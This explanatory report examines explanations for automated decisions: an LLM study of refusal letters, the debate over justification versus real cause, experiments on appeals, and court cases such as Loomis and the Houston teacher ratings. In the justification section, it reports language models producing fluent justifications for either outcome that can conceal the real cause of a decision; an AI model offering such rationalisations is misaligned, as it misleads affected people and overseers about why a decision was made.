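In one case from the study, a family applies for public housing in the United States. It has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a home it could live in, and either fact alone disqualifies it. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, had the rules and the application, but its explanation mentioned only the assets. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will refuse it because of the home.

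The loan formula, by contrast, adds up points, so the applicant can make up for her late payments by earning more or clearing her debt. The family cannot make up for owning a home by having fewer assets, because each bar applies independently and removing one leaves the others in place. In such a system, citing one reason is enough only if it shares a fact with every other reason, so that changing the shared facts can remove them all.

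Arunkumar converted seven sets of rules into programs that could check every possible case. Three covered eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four controlled access to computer systems. In six of the seven, among refusals with two or more reasons, no single correct reason was enough in 95% to 100% of cases. The exception was an access policy whose reasons all involved the same fact, the user's role. In the food assistance rules, 2,176 of the 3,108 possible refusals had more than one reason. These figures count every combination of facts equally, so they do not measure how often real applicants are refused for more than one reason.

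Arunkumar then collected 141,750 explanations from 20 language models. An explanation passed if changing only the facts it cited, without changing what the person had asked for, could reverse the decision. When a refusal had several reasons, checking whether the explanation gave a correct one did almost nothing to predict whether it would pass. The study measured this with AUROC, the probability that a check scores a randomly chosen passing explanation above a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. The correctness check scored 0.49, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. When only one reason applied, it scored 0.93 for the small open models.

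The wording of the question made a large difference to how well language models judged explanations. When Arunkumar asked three models whether the stated reasons were true, they rated 84% to 89% of the explanations highly, including many that would fail if someone acted on them. When asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97, but the weakest of the three reached only 0.67. An agency could use a strong model to screen its letters, but it would first have to test the model's judgments against the actual rules.

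The frontier models did much better than small ones at writing the explanations:

| Models | Share that passed when several reasons applied |
|---|---|
| Small open models (8 to 21 billion parameters) | 23% to 70% |
| Larger open models (27 to 32 billion parameters) | 44% to 97% |
| Frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI | 92% to 99% |

Even the frontier models averaged only 84% when four or more reasons applied. They ran at low reasoning effort or their default setting, and more effort helped some of them. On these harder cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 76% to 93%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 76% to 78%.

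The standard instructions asked models to write two to four sentences for an internal log, which encouraged them to leave out reasons. When Arunkumar told models to name every rule that caused the refusal, Gemma-3-12B's pass rate rose from 23% to 84%. An agency that runs the rules itself can do better by calculating all the reasons and giving them to the model. Three small models that received the full list averaged 95%.

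A pass means only that some change to the cited facts would change the decision, so Arunkumar also tested the advice as written. When 13 models wrote to the person who had made the request, following their advice led to approval in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. Some people cannot qualify whatever they do, because a fact such as their immigration status rules them out. The study did not measure whether the models told these people they could not qualify.

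Short letters are also common in lending. As Arunkumar notes, the official guidance on Regulation B advises American lenders that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. A lender that follows this advice could leave out a fifth reason that was enough by itself to refuse the applicant.

An incomplete list of reasons can also lead people to spend time on a challenge that doesn't change the decision. If the housing agency overstated the family's assets, the family could spend months proving it. The agency would have to correct the figure, but it could still lawfully refuse the family because of the home, which it left out of its letter.

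## Must an explanation give the real cause, or is a justification enough?

The housing agency gave the family one true reason and left out another. A deployer can also send a letter that gives sound, lawful reasons that played no part in the software's decision. Such a letter justifies the decision but doesn't faithfully explain it. Some lawyers and philosophers think a justification is what an affected person really needs, and that human decision makers have rarely offered more.

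### The case for justification

People often misreport their own motives. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in a 1977 review. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, shoppers praised the knit or the weave. Nobody mentioned the position, and almost all denied that it could have affected their choice.

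Judges may be no better at giving the real causes of their decisions. A 2011 study found that Israeli parole boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. Critics attribute much of the drop to the order of the cases, but if tiredness or hunger did play a part, no ruling would have mentioned it.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) point out in *Justifiability and AI* that appeal courts can review a decision without knowing what really caused it. An American appeal court usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them and looks for legal errors. Even if the appeal judges suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor favours the police, they review the reasons in the written opinion and don't investigate the judge's motives, except in extreme cases such as bribery.

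Babic and colleagues distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Their example is a man who donates blood because he wants a free test for an infection. His wish for a test explains the donation but is a poor normative reason for it, because he could have seen a doctor without putting anyone at risk. They argue that LIME and SHAP are supposed to give motivating reasons but fail to do so. A justification is supposed to give only normative reasons, so nobody can fault it for missing the real cause. They want people to write these justifications and doubt that software should.

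Some researchers conclude that people can trust a reliable, justifiable model without understanding it, just as they trust paracetamol even though scientists still do not fully know how it works.

### Górski's version for credit scoring

Górski starts from a distinction in the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at an idea (the context of discovery) and the reasons for accepting it (the context of justification). The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of the evidence for it.

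On this view, an account of how a model processed someone's data belongs to discovery, like an account of how a judge's mind wandered during a hearing. Górski calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because they let a lender comply formally without giving the consumer any useful information. In earlier research he cites, lawyers were unsure what to make of the text passages that explanation tools had highlighted.

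Górski would still allow technical explanations, but argues that the right to explanation protects borrowers only if it also includes a legal justification. That justification would state the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and show how the decision follows from them. He compares a bank that uses a credit score to a judge who hears an expert witness. Polish judges rarely depart from expert opinions, but they cannot justify a judgment merely by saying that an expert decided the matter.

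A justification would be more useful to the loan applicant than a list of SHAP values because she could check every step. A letter might state that her file shows two late payments, that the lender's policy deducts 8 points for each, that the law permits this, and that her score of 50 is below the threshold of 60.

She could do so, however, because the letter describes the formula the lender really used. A lender with an opaque model could write an equally orderly letter about a policy the model does not follow. That letter would not satisfy the Court of Justice of the European Union, which requires an account of the principles "actually applied". SCL's *Automated decisions based on profiling* observes that a company must know which criteria it relied on before it can tell someone what they were. In European data protection law, a justification can therefore add to a faithful explanation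 but not replace it.

### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

The comparison with judges overlooks that a judge's reasons can be reviewed. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) explains that the European Convention on Human Rights entitles litigants to a reasoned judgment. If an appeal court finds the reasons unsound, it can set the judgment aside. American courts are stricter with federal agencies. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), they have judged an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot defend it later with a better reason.

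Reasons also affect later cases. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in 1995 that anyone who gives a reason makes a commitment, because a reason is more general than the decision it supports. A judge who rules against a tenant for giving notice by email will have to treat the next tenant's email the same way or explain the difference.

Suppose the loan applicant applies to two lenders, and both refuse her. At the first, a loan officer decides and writes, "We refuse anyone with two or more late payments." At the second, an opaque model makes the decision, and an explanation module produces the same sentence.

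| What she shows | The loan officer's reason | The module's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The late payments belong to someone else | The officer has to approve her or find a new reason, which she can also challenge | The lender corrects the record and reruns the model; if it refuses her again, the module produces another reason |
| The lender approved someone else with two late payments | The officer has to explain the difference or abandon the reason | The explanation was inaccurate; an engineer can adjust the module, and the refusal stands |
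| A later applicant has two late payments and gets a loan | She can use the approval as evidence that the stated policy was not the real one | The approval shows only that the module described the model badly |

In the first row, correcting the record helps her at the second lender only if the late payments really influenced the model. In the other two rows, she has completely refuted the explanation, but the model is unchanged and will treat the next applicant the same way. Leonelli makes this point about LIME and SHAP, arguing that someone who challenges their explanations is challenging another system's approximation of the model.

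People are not always bound by the reasons they give for a decision. Appeal courts sometimes uphold a judgment for reasons the trial judge never gave, and private lenders do not have to follow precedents. A loan officer whose first reason is refuted can look for another. But each new reason gives the applicant something else to check, and in employment cases American courts can treat an employer's shifting reasons as a sign that it is hiding the real one.

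Nothing about software prevents its explanations from binding a lender. A judge's reasons are binding because the legal system holds the judge to them, and a lender could likewise promise to reverse any refusal whose stated reason proves false. Developers can also build systems in which the stated reasons determine the outcome, or the decision can be left to a person. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues for using AI in supporting roles that leave someone able to explain the decision, and against systems that reduce people to checking outputs.

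### A justification for either outcome

Even a binding justification may conceal an unlawful cause. Most loan applications contain some facts in the applicant's favour and some against, so a fluent writer, such as a language model, can defend either result. One model that Arcuschin and colleagues tested cited the same debt-to-income ratio in defending both a refusal and an approval. Górski accepts that language models can write "seemingly convincing" justifications, and hopes to make them more dependable by adding logical rules that express expert knowledge.

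If a system can write an equally good lawful justification whether or not religion changed its decision, the justification is not evidence for or against discrimination. Making the justification more logical would not solve this problem.

People can do the same. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the US Supreme Court reviewed a trial in which Georgia prosecutors had rejected all four black candidates who qualified for the jury. The law let them reject candidates for many reasons, but not race. They said they rejected one woman because she was divorced and, at 34, too young. Both facts were true, and either could have been a lawful reason. But the prosecutors had accepted white candidates who were divorced or younger, and their notes, which the defence obtained about two decades later, marked the black candidates with a "B". The court found that race had motivated the prosecutors.

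The defence needed the notes and a comparison with similar candidates to discover this, because nobody could have found it from the stated reasons alone. When software makes the decision, an investigator can create the comparison by changing the file and running the software again.

A deployer may prefer not to know why its system made a decision. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) studied people who acted as lenders and used an AI system's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the system penalised women or borrowers who were not white, participants were more likely to override it. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they still sought the predictions but avoided the explanations. A rule that required only a justification would let a real lender use the predictions and avoid the explanations too.

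Babic and colleagues partly answer this, because they would also examine a system's results across many people. They imagine a queue for kidneys in which 50 white patients, all older and in poor health, come ahead of 50 young, healthy black patients, one of whom, Tom, is 57th. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify his position, though they consider the possibility that the hospital assigned places by tossing coins.

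That justification works only if the hospital really tossed coins, which is a question about cause. A fair random draw would put all the white patients first about once in 10^29 attempts, so Tom would have good reason to doubt that the hospital had used one. If the pattern were less extreme, he would need to know how the hospital had produced the queue. He would also need to know this to check whether the hospital had followed a moral rule that Babic and colleagues suggest a society might adopt, that race should never enter into such decisions.

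### The double-standard argument

In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors argued that critics of opaque software apply a double standard, because human decision-making is opaque too. When a person explains a decision, people usually accept an account of that person's beliefs and aims without asking what happened in their brain. Zerilli and his co-authors thought automated systems should explain their decisions at about the same level. The law firm Debevoise has made a similar argument about decisions on jobs and loans.

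This is a good reply to anyone who demands a neural network's complete parameters, which would be equivalent to a brain scan, but it is weaker when an applicant asks whether her religion affected the result. Courts and tribunals also ask human decision makers that kind of question, and the prosecutors in *Foster* lost because of the answer.

People also accept justifications from one another because they cannot get the real causes. Nobody can make a loan officer forget an application and judge it afresh with only the applicant's religion changed. A lender can do this with a model in minutes, so the demand for a real cause is much easier to meet. One model may also decide cases that would otherwise go to hundreds of officers with different prejudices, so a single fault can affect every case. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh go further and argue that in some situations algorithms should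 meet a higher standard of transparency than people.

### Philosophers on the right to an explanation

The best-known philosophical defence of a right to explanation, Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022), bases the right on informed self-advocacy, a set of abilities that people need when an institution they cannot avoid has power over them. These are the abilities to represent their interests to those who make the rules, to plan their lives around the rules, and to hold decision makers to account for mistakes. Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial* can do none of this, because nobody tells him the charge or the procedure. Vredenburgh compares him to teachers in Washington, D.C., who lost their jobs after a complex, secret model rated them, and could find nobody to explain why.

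Vredenburgh argues that an interest justifies a right only if the interest is important and under threat, the right is necessary to protect it, and the burden the right imposes is tolerable. To limit that burden, she would require only a general account of the rules and the main reasons for them, with free expert help in using it. She thinks people can usually hold an institution to account without learning the motives behind a particular decision. For example, an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments assumed that people earned their income evenly across the year. Seasonal workers who learned this could see why it had wrongly assigned them income in months without work.

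A general account works when the rule itself is faulty, but it will not reveal that a model has departed from sensible published rules in one case. For discrimination, Vredenburgh looks to statistics. If an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the group selected most often, American regulators treat the gap as a warning sign, and the employer may then have to justify its methods. This comparison can expose a pattern, but a single rejected applicant cannot see it.

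Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations would be valuable but raises three doubts about a right to them:

- It may be impossible to identify the factors that made a difference in a complex model.
- People often want to know why a factor mattered, and software may have no reasons to give. A lender might use loan history because it shows responsible borrowing or because it tracks wealth, and the second seems less fair. Asking the software to account for itself is like asking a cloud to explain the rain.
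- A right would demand far more openness than anyone has asked of bank managers or actuaries.

Taylor therefore proposes judging automated decisions by their outcomes, such as whether they consistently favour the rich, but acknowledges it is unclear how well this would protect individual autonomy.

The first doubt applies more to complete explanations than to counterfactuals, which Huang and Grote note are easy to generate. The second holds for the software, but the company that chose to use loan history can explain that choice. The third raises a serious concern about cost, though the United States has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s.

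In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject the right in most cases, arguing that explanations are usually superfluous, impossible to obtain, or worse than other ways of getting what people want from them. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision about an individual, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

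Those cases matter most to someone contesting a decision. They may be rare, but nobody can pick them out beforehand, because only the explanation would reveal them. Whether this justifies giving everyone an explanation depends on how much explanations cost and how many errors an audit or a check of the record would catch without them.

Cordasco and Véliz (2026) take a position in between. They argue that self-advocacy requires explanations that are true and open to independent checking. Demanding such explanations would make decisions less accurate when nobody can state the criteria in advance. Self-advocacy therefore cannot support a general right to explanation, but legality, fairness and trust can support one in particular settings. For example, a benefits office applying a statute would owe a fuller explanation than a publisher choosing between novels.

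### Which legal questions turn on cause

| Question | What it turns on | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did she meet the criteria for a benefit? | Justification | Her true record and the rule |
| Did a protected characteristic change the result? | Cause | Reruns with only that characteristic changed |
| Did the decision maker rely on something irrelevant? | Cause | The inputs and tests of their influence |
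| Does a neutral rule harm a protected group without good reason? | Effects on the group, then justification | Outcome statistics and the deployer's case for the rule |

If a statute entitles everyone below a certain income to a benefit, an applicant who proves her income is low enough should receive it, regardless of how the software reached its decision to refuse her. If her income is too high, showing that the software reasoned badly will usually not help her.

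In cases of direct discrimination, however, a refusal can be unlawful even when the deployer had other grounds for it. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employment case, the US Supreme Court described the usual test of causation as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. A counterfactual explanation uses the same method. Indirect discrimination depends on the effects of a rule that applies to everyone, so the deployer's reasons for keeping the rule become central.

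Courts also look for irrelevant considerations and false reasons in decisions by public bodies. In 2019 the US Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census, although it accepted that the government had the power to ask one. Officials said they needed the data to enforce voting rights law. The court concluded from the record that this reason was contrived, though it might have been good enough if it had been the real one.

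A private lender generally has no legal duty to lend, even to someone who passes its own threshold. The loan applicant may therefore have no statutory criteria to rely on, unlike someone claiming a benefit. If her record is accurate, her best legal argument may be that a forbidden factor caused the refusal. To make that argument, she would need evidence of the cause.

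## Do explanations help people challenge decisions, or persuade them not to?

An explanation may give a person affected by a decision grounds to challenge it, or it may convince her that she has none. Researchers have tested this mostly by asking people how fair they find an imagined decision, how much they trust it and whether they would appeal.

### Explained court rulings

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation, according to ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. Participants gave all their ratings on a seven-point scale.

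| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

The two explanations lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 and 0.93 points. The average with each explanation was still above the midpoint of 4, so participants who received one still leaned towards appealing, but less strongly.

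Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Participants may therefore have been responding largely to the court explaining itself at all. If so, a court could gain much of the extra trust with an explanation that told people little about whether the ruling was right.

The researchers present the results as good news for the perceived legitimacy of courts. A person who decides not to appeal a correct ruling saves herself time, money and disappointment, and the court can spend its time on other cases. But if the ruling is wrong, she gives up her chance to have it corrected.

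We cannot tell from the total number of appeals whether explanations help people challenge decisions or persuade them not to. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, 100 of them wrong, and the appeal judges reverse every wrong ruling that is appealed and no others.

| Explanation | Appeals against the 900 right rulings | Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | All appeals | Share that succeed |
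|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 540 | 60 | 600 | 10% |
| One that reassures everyone equally | 405 | 45 | 450 | 10% |
| One that helps people recognise errors | 360 | 90 | 450 | 20% |

Both explanations cut appeals by a quarter. The reassuring one leaves 55 wrong rulings standing, 15 more than if the court had given no explanation, while the informative one leaves only 10. An experiment can distinguish these effects only if it includes both right and wrong rulings and compares how people respond to each. The press release describes groups that differed in the explanation they received but does not mention this comparison, so the Dublin results are compatible with either effect.

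### Legal experts and a wrongly refused customer

The study of legal experts by State and colleagues varied whether the decision was correct. The researchers trained a model on German credit data and chose two customers it had classed as too risky for a loan, one correctly and one wrongly. The nine experts answered a questionnaire as if they were the bank's in-house legal adviser.

For each customer, each expert judged a SHAP chart of the model's general behaviour and two of three other explanations: a SHAP chart for that customer, a table of counterfactuals, and a pair of rules, one leading to refusal and the other to approval.

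The experts found the explanations unclear and incomplete, and State and colleagues could not declare any of the methods compliant with the GDPR. The experts' views on compliance depended closely on whether an explanation would help the customer exercise her rights, a stricter test than whether it would reassure her.

The researchers combined the experts' answers about the correct and incorrect refusals because the answers differed little and the group was small. A study of nine people cannot establish that explanations never reveal a mistake, but the result is unsurprising, since an explanation can be true without showing whether the refusal was right. The researchers also assumed that the bank gave its explanations voluntarily and did not manipulate them, so the experts had difficulties even with a cooperative bank.

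### An empty reason also helps

A larger experiment in Germany tested how much information a letter needs before people consider a decision fairer. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people three decisions by public authorities about an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a daycare place and admission to a master's course. Some read that a person had made the decisions, and others that the process was fully automated.

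Each letter gave one of five levels of explanation. In the daycare case, the least detailed letter told a mother only that the authority could not offer her child a place. A second added that the authority allocates places under "the applicable regulations", which is true of any lawful decision and so does not explain this one. A third described the general criteria. The last two also discussed her case. One told her that the centres she had chosen were full, and the other that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

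The table shows how much each kind of reason raised perceived fairness on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave no reason. The figures combine results for all three decisions.

| Reasons in the letter | Decision by a person | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "The applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Criteria and the cause of this refusal | +0.82 | +1.22 |
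| Criteria and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |

Participants preferred reasons about the individual case, which are also more useful to someone considering a challenge. The mother who learns that her chosen centres are full can ask the centres whether this is true. But the empty sentence, which gave her nothing to check, also made decisions seem fairer. When a person had rejected the university applicant, it made the decision seem as fair as the individual reasons did.

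Henning and Langenbach studied whether giving reasons could make automated government more acceptable. Participants generally rated automated decisions as less fair than human ones, by at least 0.47 points when the decision letter gave no individual reasons and by about 0.2 points when it did. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) similarly found that people saw a smaller difference in fairness between human and AI judges' rulings when the AI's rulings were easier to interpret.

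A deployer that judges its letters by such ratings could therefore raise its ratings without helping anyone find a mistake. Participants in the German experiment were not asked whether they would appeal, so the results cannot show how many people the empty sentence would have deterred.

### Explanation, human oversight and a right to appeal

European data protection law gives people several safeguards at once, so it helps to know what each one contributes. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, separated three of them in an experiment with 267 people. Everyone read about Kim, a fictional customer whose online loan application a bank had rejected. The researchers varied four things independently:

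- **Explanation:** the bank either listed only the information it had requested, or also gave the weight of each item and the changes that would have led to approval.
- **Human oversight:** the process was either fully automated, or an employee checked decisions about which the software was not confident.
- **Appeal:** Kim had no appeal, could object and send new information to the original decision maker, or could ask a different person to decide afresh on the same information.
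- **Stakes:** the loan was for a home or a holiday.

Explanations made participants think that the bank had informed Kim more fairly, and accounted for about 22% of the variation in those ratings after setting aside the other factors. Explanations did not significantly improve the overall rating of the procedure, but a right to appeal did, accounting for about 14% of the variation on the same basis. Neither human oversight nor the stakes had a detectable effect on how fair the procedure seemed.

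Participants' ratings of the procedure also predicted how fair they considered the whole process better than their ratings of the information did. A one-point higher procedure rating was associated with a 0.87-point higher overall fairness rating, compared with 0.27 points for the information rating. This suggests that an explanation did not substitute for an appeal in this experiment.

In Kim's case, the right to appeal improved ratings by about the same amount with or without an explanation. Yurrita and colleagues had expected an explanation to change how much people valued an appeal, partly because of an earlier experiment by Jakob Schoeffer and co-authors. In that experiment, explanations improved people's view of the information they received but also led them to question how the decision process used it. An explanation can therefore prompt criticism as well as acceptance.

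Even with an appeal, participants doubted that Kim had much say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's opportunity to express a view at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with a chance to object, and −0.65 with a new decision by another person. They rated Kim's influence over the outcome below −1 in all three cases. An appeal mainly convinced them that the bank could correct a mistake. In written comments, 47 of the 267 participants asked for a chance to discuss or negotiate the decision with a person.

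The researchers had chosen the explanation after asking 58 other people about five types. The most popular type for preparing a challenge combined the weight of each factor with a counterfactual. It received 29% of the votes, while a counterfactual alone received 17%. When asked what they would challenge, 28 of the 58 named the factors or their weights, and 10 named the use of AI at all. Neither complaint would help the loan applicant whose record contains someone else's late payments, since the lender's factors and weights may be reasonable. But the participants were judging a fictional application, so they had no bank statements of their own to compare with it.

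### Does a human in the process make a difference?

A later experiment, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), found more benefit from involving a person. Its 223 participants read about a city that used software to detect illegal holiday rentals. They considered the decision maker more capable and better intentioned when a person worked with the software than when the software acted alone. It made no clear difference whether the software followed fixed rules or estimated probabilities, or whether the data was public or non-public.

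People who thought the decision maker capable and honest also thought the process fairer, and involving a person seemed to improve perceived fairness by improving these judgments. This doesn't directly contradict the result for Kim, because the two experiments concerned different decisions and the bank employee looked only at uncertain cases. But it suggests that deployers can't assume every form of human involvement will reassure people, and even if people are reassured, that doesn't show that the person involved corrects mistakes.

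Interviews give a better idea of what affected people want help with. Yurrita and co-authors spoke to 21 people who had rented out their homes. The interviewees asked for help making sense of a decision, support in challenging it, and clarity about who was responsible. An explanation alone mainly meets the first request.

Yurrita (2023) argues in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that researchers should judge explanations by their connection to the right to contest, not as ends in themselves. People would then also need to know why an organisation built the system and chose to use it. For example, someone accused of running an illegal rental might want to challenge the city's decision to use software to find offenders, and a list of the factors in her own case would not explain that decision.

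### From intentions to appeals

Real defendants show a similar pattern to the Dublin participants. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* surveyed 189 people involved in Dutch criminal cases. Those who felt the court had treated them more fairly trusted judges more, viewed the outcome more favourably and were less inclined to protest against it. Each additional standard deviation of perceived fairness was associated with an intention to protest that was 0.45 standard deviations lower.

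These defendants had real outcomes at stake, but the survey doesn't show that fair treatment caused the difference. Someone who receives a light sentence may remember the hearing more favorably and also have less reason to protest. The survey also measured defendants' intentions, and intending to appeal takes much less effort than appealing.

Few people appeal when a private Medicare plan in the United States refuses to pay for a treatment. These plans, called Medicare Advantage, serve people covered by Medicare, the federal programme mainly for those aged 65 and over, and often require approval before they will pay for a treatment. According to the health policy research group KFF, insurers made nearly 53 million of these approval decisions in 2024 and fully or partly refused about 4.1 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the refusals, but insurers fully or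 partly reversed their decision in 80.7% of those appeals.

That is roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, while about 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged. The figures cover decisions by people as well as software, so they don't measure how contestable automated decisions are in particular. But they show how rarely people appeal, even when most appeals succeed.

A reversal rate of about 80% does not measure how often refusals are wrong, because patients and doctors probably appeal their strongest cases, and an insurer may change its decision because the doctor sends a record that was missing the first time. A better estimate comes from a 2022 report by the inspector general of the US health department, which sampled refusals by large Medicare Advantage insurers from June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. It found that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage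 rules.

If the same share applied to the refusals of 2024, more than 500,000 would have been wrong under those rules. Even if all 380,000 reversals had corrected such mistakes, at least 150,000 would have remained. The number left uncorrected is probably higher, because some reversals resulted from new documents. This is a rough estimate, since the sample was five years old by then and insurers may have changed their practices.

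The low appeal rate is unlikely to be due to a complete lack of reasons, because federal rules already require insurers to state their specific reasons for a refusal and tell patients how to appeal. Those reasons may still be vague or hard to understand, but patients face other obstacles too. In a 2023 KFF survey, most insured adults did not know, or were not sure, that they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. An appeal also takes time and paperwork, often from a doctor's office, and a patient may be too ill to pursue it or unable to wait for the answer. Some people instead pay for the treatment themselves, accept an alternative, or go without.

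We can't tell from the appeal figures how much each obstacle matters, because they don't include what the letters said or why people gave up. An insurer could partly answer this by randomly assigning patients to receive different letters and having independent doctors review a sample of the refusals in each group, including those that nobody appealed. A clearer letter would spare people wasted effort if it reduced appeals only against correct refusals, but if it also reduced appeals against incorrect ones, the insurer would be saving money on treatment it owed.

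## What has decided real disputes over automated decisions?

Courts and regulators have ruled on software that scored criminal defendants, rated teachers, set budgets for disabled people, suspended drivers and searched for benefit fraud. Most people who won did so because the deployer had not given them something it owed them, such as a usable notice or a human review, and few had to prove that the decision itself was wrong.

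### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing him, the judge received scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. It rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime, and Loomis's history on supervision as reasons to rule out probation.

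According to *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, a July 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision, Loomis could check some of what went into his COMPAS scores. His report listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, including his 12 previous arrests. But he could not find out how COMPAS weighted the answers, because its maker, Northpointe, treated this as a trade secret. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the judge did not know which population the program had compared him with.

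Loomis argued that the secrecy violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. The court disagreed, partly because he could correct the answers and offer other evidence about his risk. It also concluded that the scores had not determined the sentence. When Loomis asked for a new hearing, the trial judge had said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without them.

The outcome therefore depended partly on a judge's account of what had influenced the sentence, although the judge had cited the risk assessment as one of the reasons at the time. Nobody could test that account by rerunning the judge's decision, as they could with a program's.

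Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The two sides disagreed about how it did so because Northpointe kept the method secret. Loomis lost on this point because he could not meet his burden of proving, by clear and convincing evidence, that the judge had relied on his sex.

The court did limit the use of risk scores in later cases. A score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community, and any report containing COMPAS scores must warn judges that the method is secret and that some studies have questioned its treatment of minority offenders. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet they had refused a brief from Northpointe.

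### Teacher ratings that nobody could recalculate

In Houston, a secret score could cost teachers their jobs. The school district used software from the company SAS to compare the growth in test results of each teacher's students with the state average. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how the software produced a rating:

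Teacher's index = estimated effect on test results / standard error of the estimate

The district treated teachers with an index below −2 as ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15% of them. If the standard error is 2 points, a teacher with an estimated effect of −4.02 gets an index of −2.01 and falls into the lowest category, while one with −3.98 gets −1.99 and does not. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between two such teachers.

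Each teacher received a general description of the method and a list of the students whose results counted. To check the rating, a teacher would also have needed the program and the results of students across the state. SAS withheld the program even from the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them despite having far more access than any teacher. If someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because it would have had to pay to reanalyze all its teachers, and that could have changed other teachers' ratings.

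The court relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The samples had been destroyed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an explanation of the laboratory's general methods was no substitute. The court held that teachers likewise needed a chance to test the accuracy of their scores. The district replied that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. That argument had succeeded against Loomis, but the Houston judge rejected it because the district had official targets for removing teachers with low scores.

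The teachers did not have to prove that any score was wrong. But they lost their claim that the ratings were too unreliable to use, because the US Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". They could therefore go to trial over whether SAS had calculated a rating correctly, but not over whether the rating measured good teaching. The judge also would not make SAS reveal its secrets, and wrote that the proper remedy was to overturn the district's policy.

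The case did not go to trial. In October 2017, the district agreed to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal fees (American School & University, *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*, 2017). According to the American Federation of Teachers, the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

### A readable formula built on bad data

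In Idaho, people could see the calculation but still couldn't tell why their support had gone down. The state gives adults with developmental disabilities an annual budget for care at home or in the community. An assessor records each person's needs on a form, and software calculates the budget from the answers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives figures for a woman it calls K.C. The software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a total of $30,167.94 before other adjustments.

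Like the loan formula, this is an interpretable model, and the state sent people a copy of the calculation with their budget notice. But the notices did not explain why budgets had fallen in 2011, and a calculation of this year's budget does not show what has changed since last year. The court twice rejected the state's proposed notices, restored the earlier budgets and barred further cuts until it approved a notice. According to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the state argued on appeal that a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property, but the appeal court upheld the injunction.

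The lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, also gave the plaintiffs' lawyers access to the state's records and staff. They learned that the state had started with 3,512 records to build the tool, but the statistical software could use only 733. Many of the others had missing data or obvious errors, such as a budget of $24 million for one person. Officials estimated that the tool set budgets too low for up to 15% of people, but they had never checked the actual number. They also had not updated the tool every year, though they knew they should.

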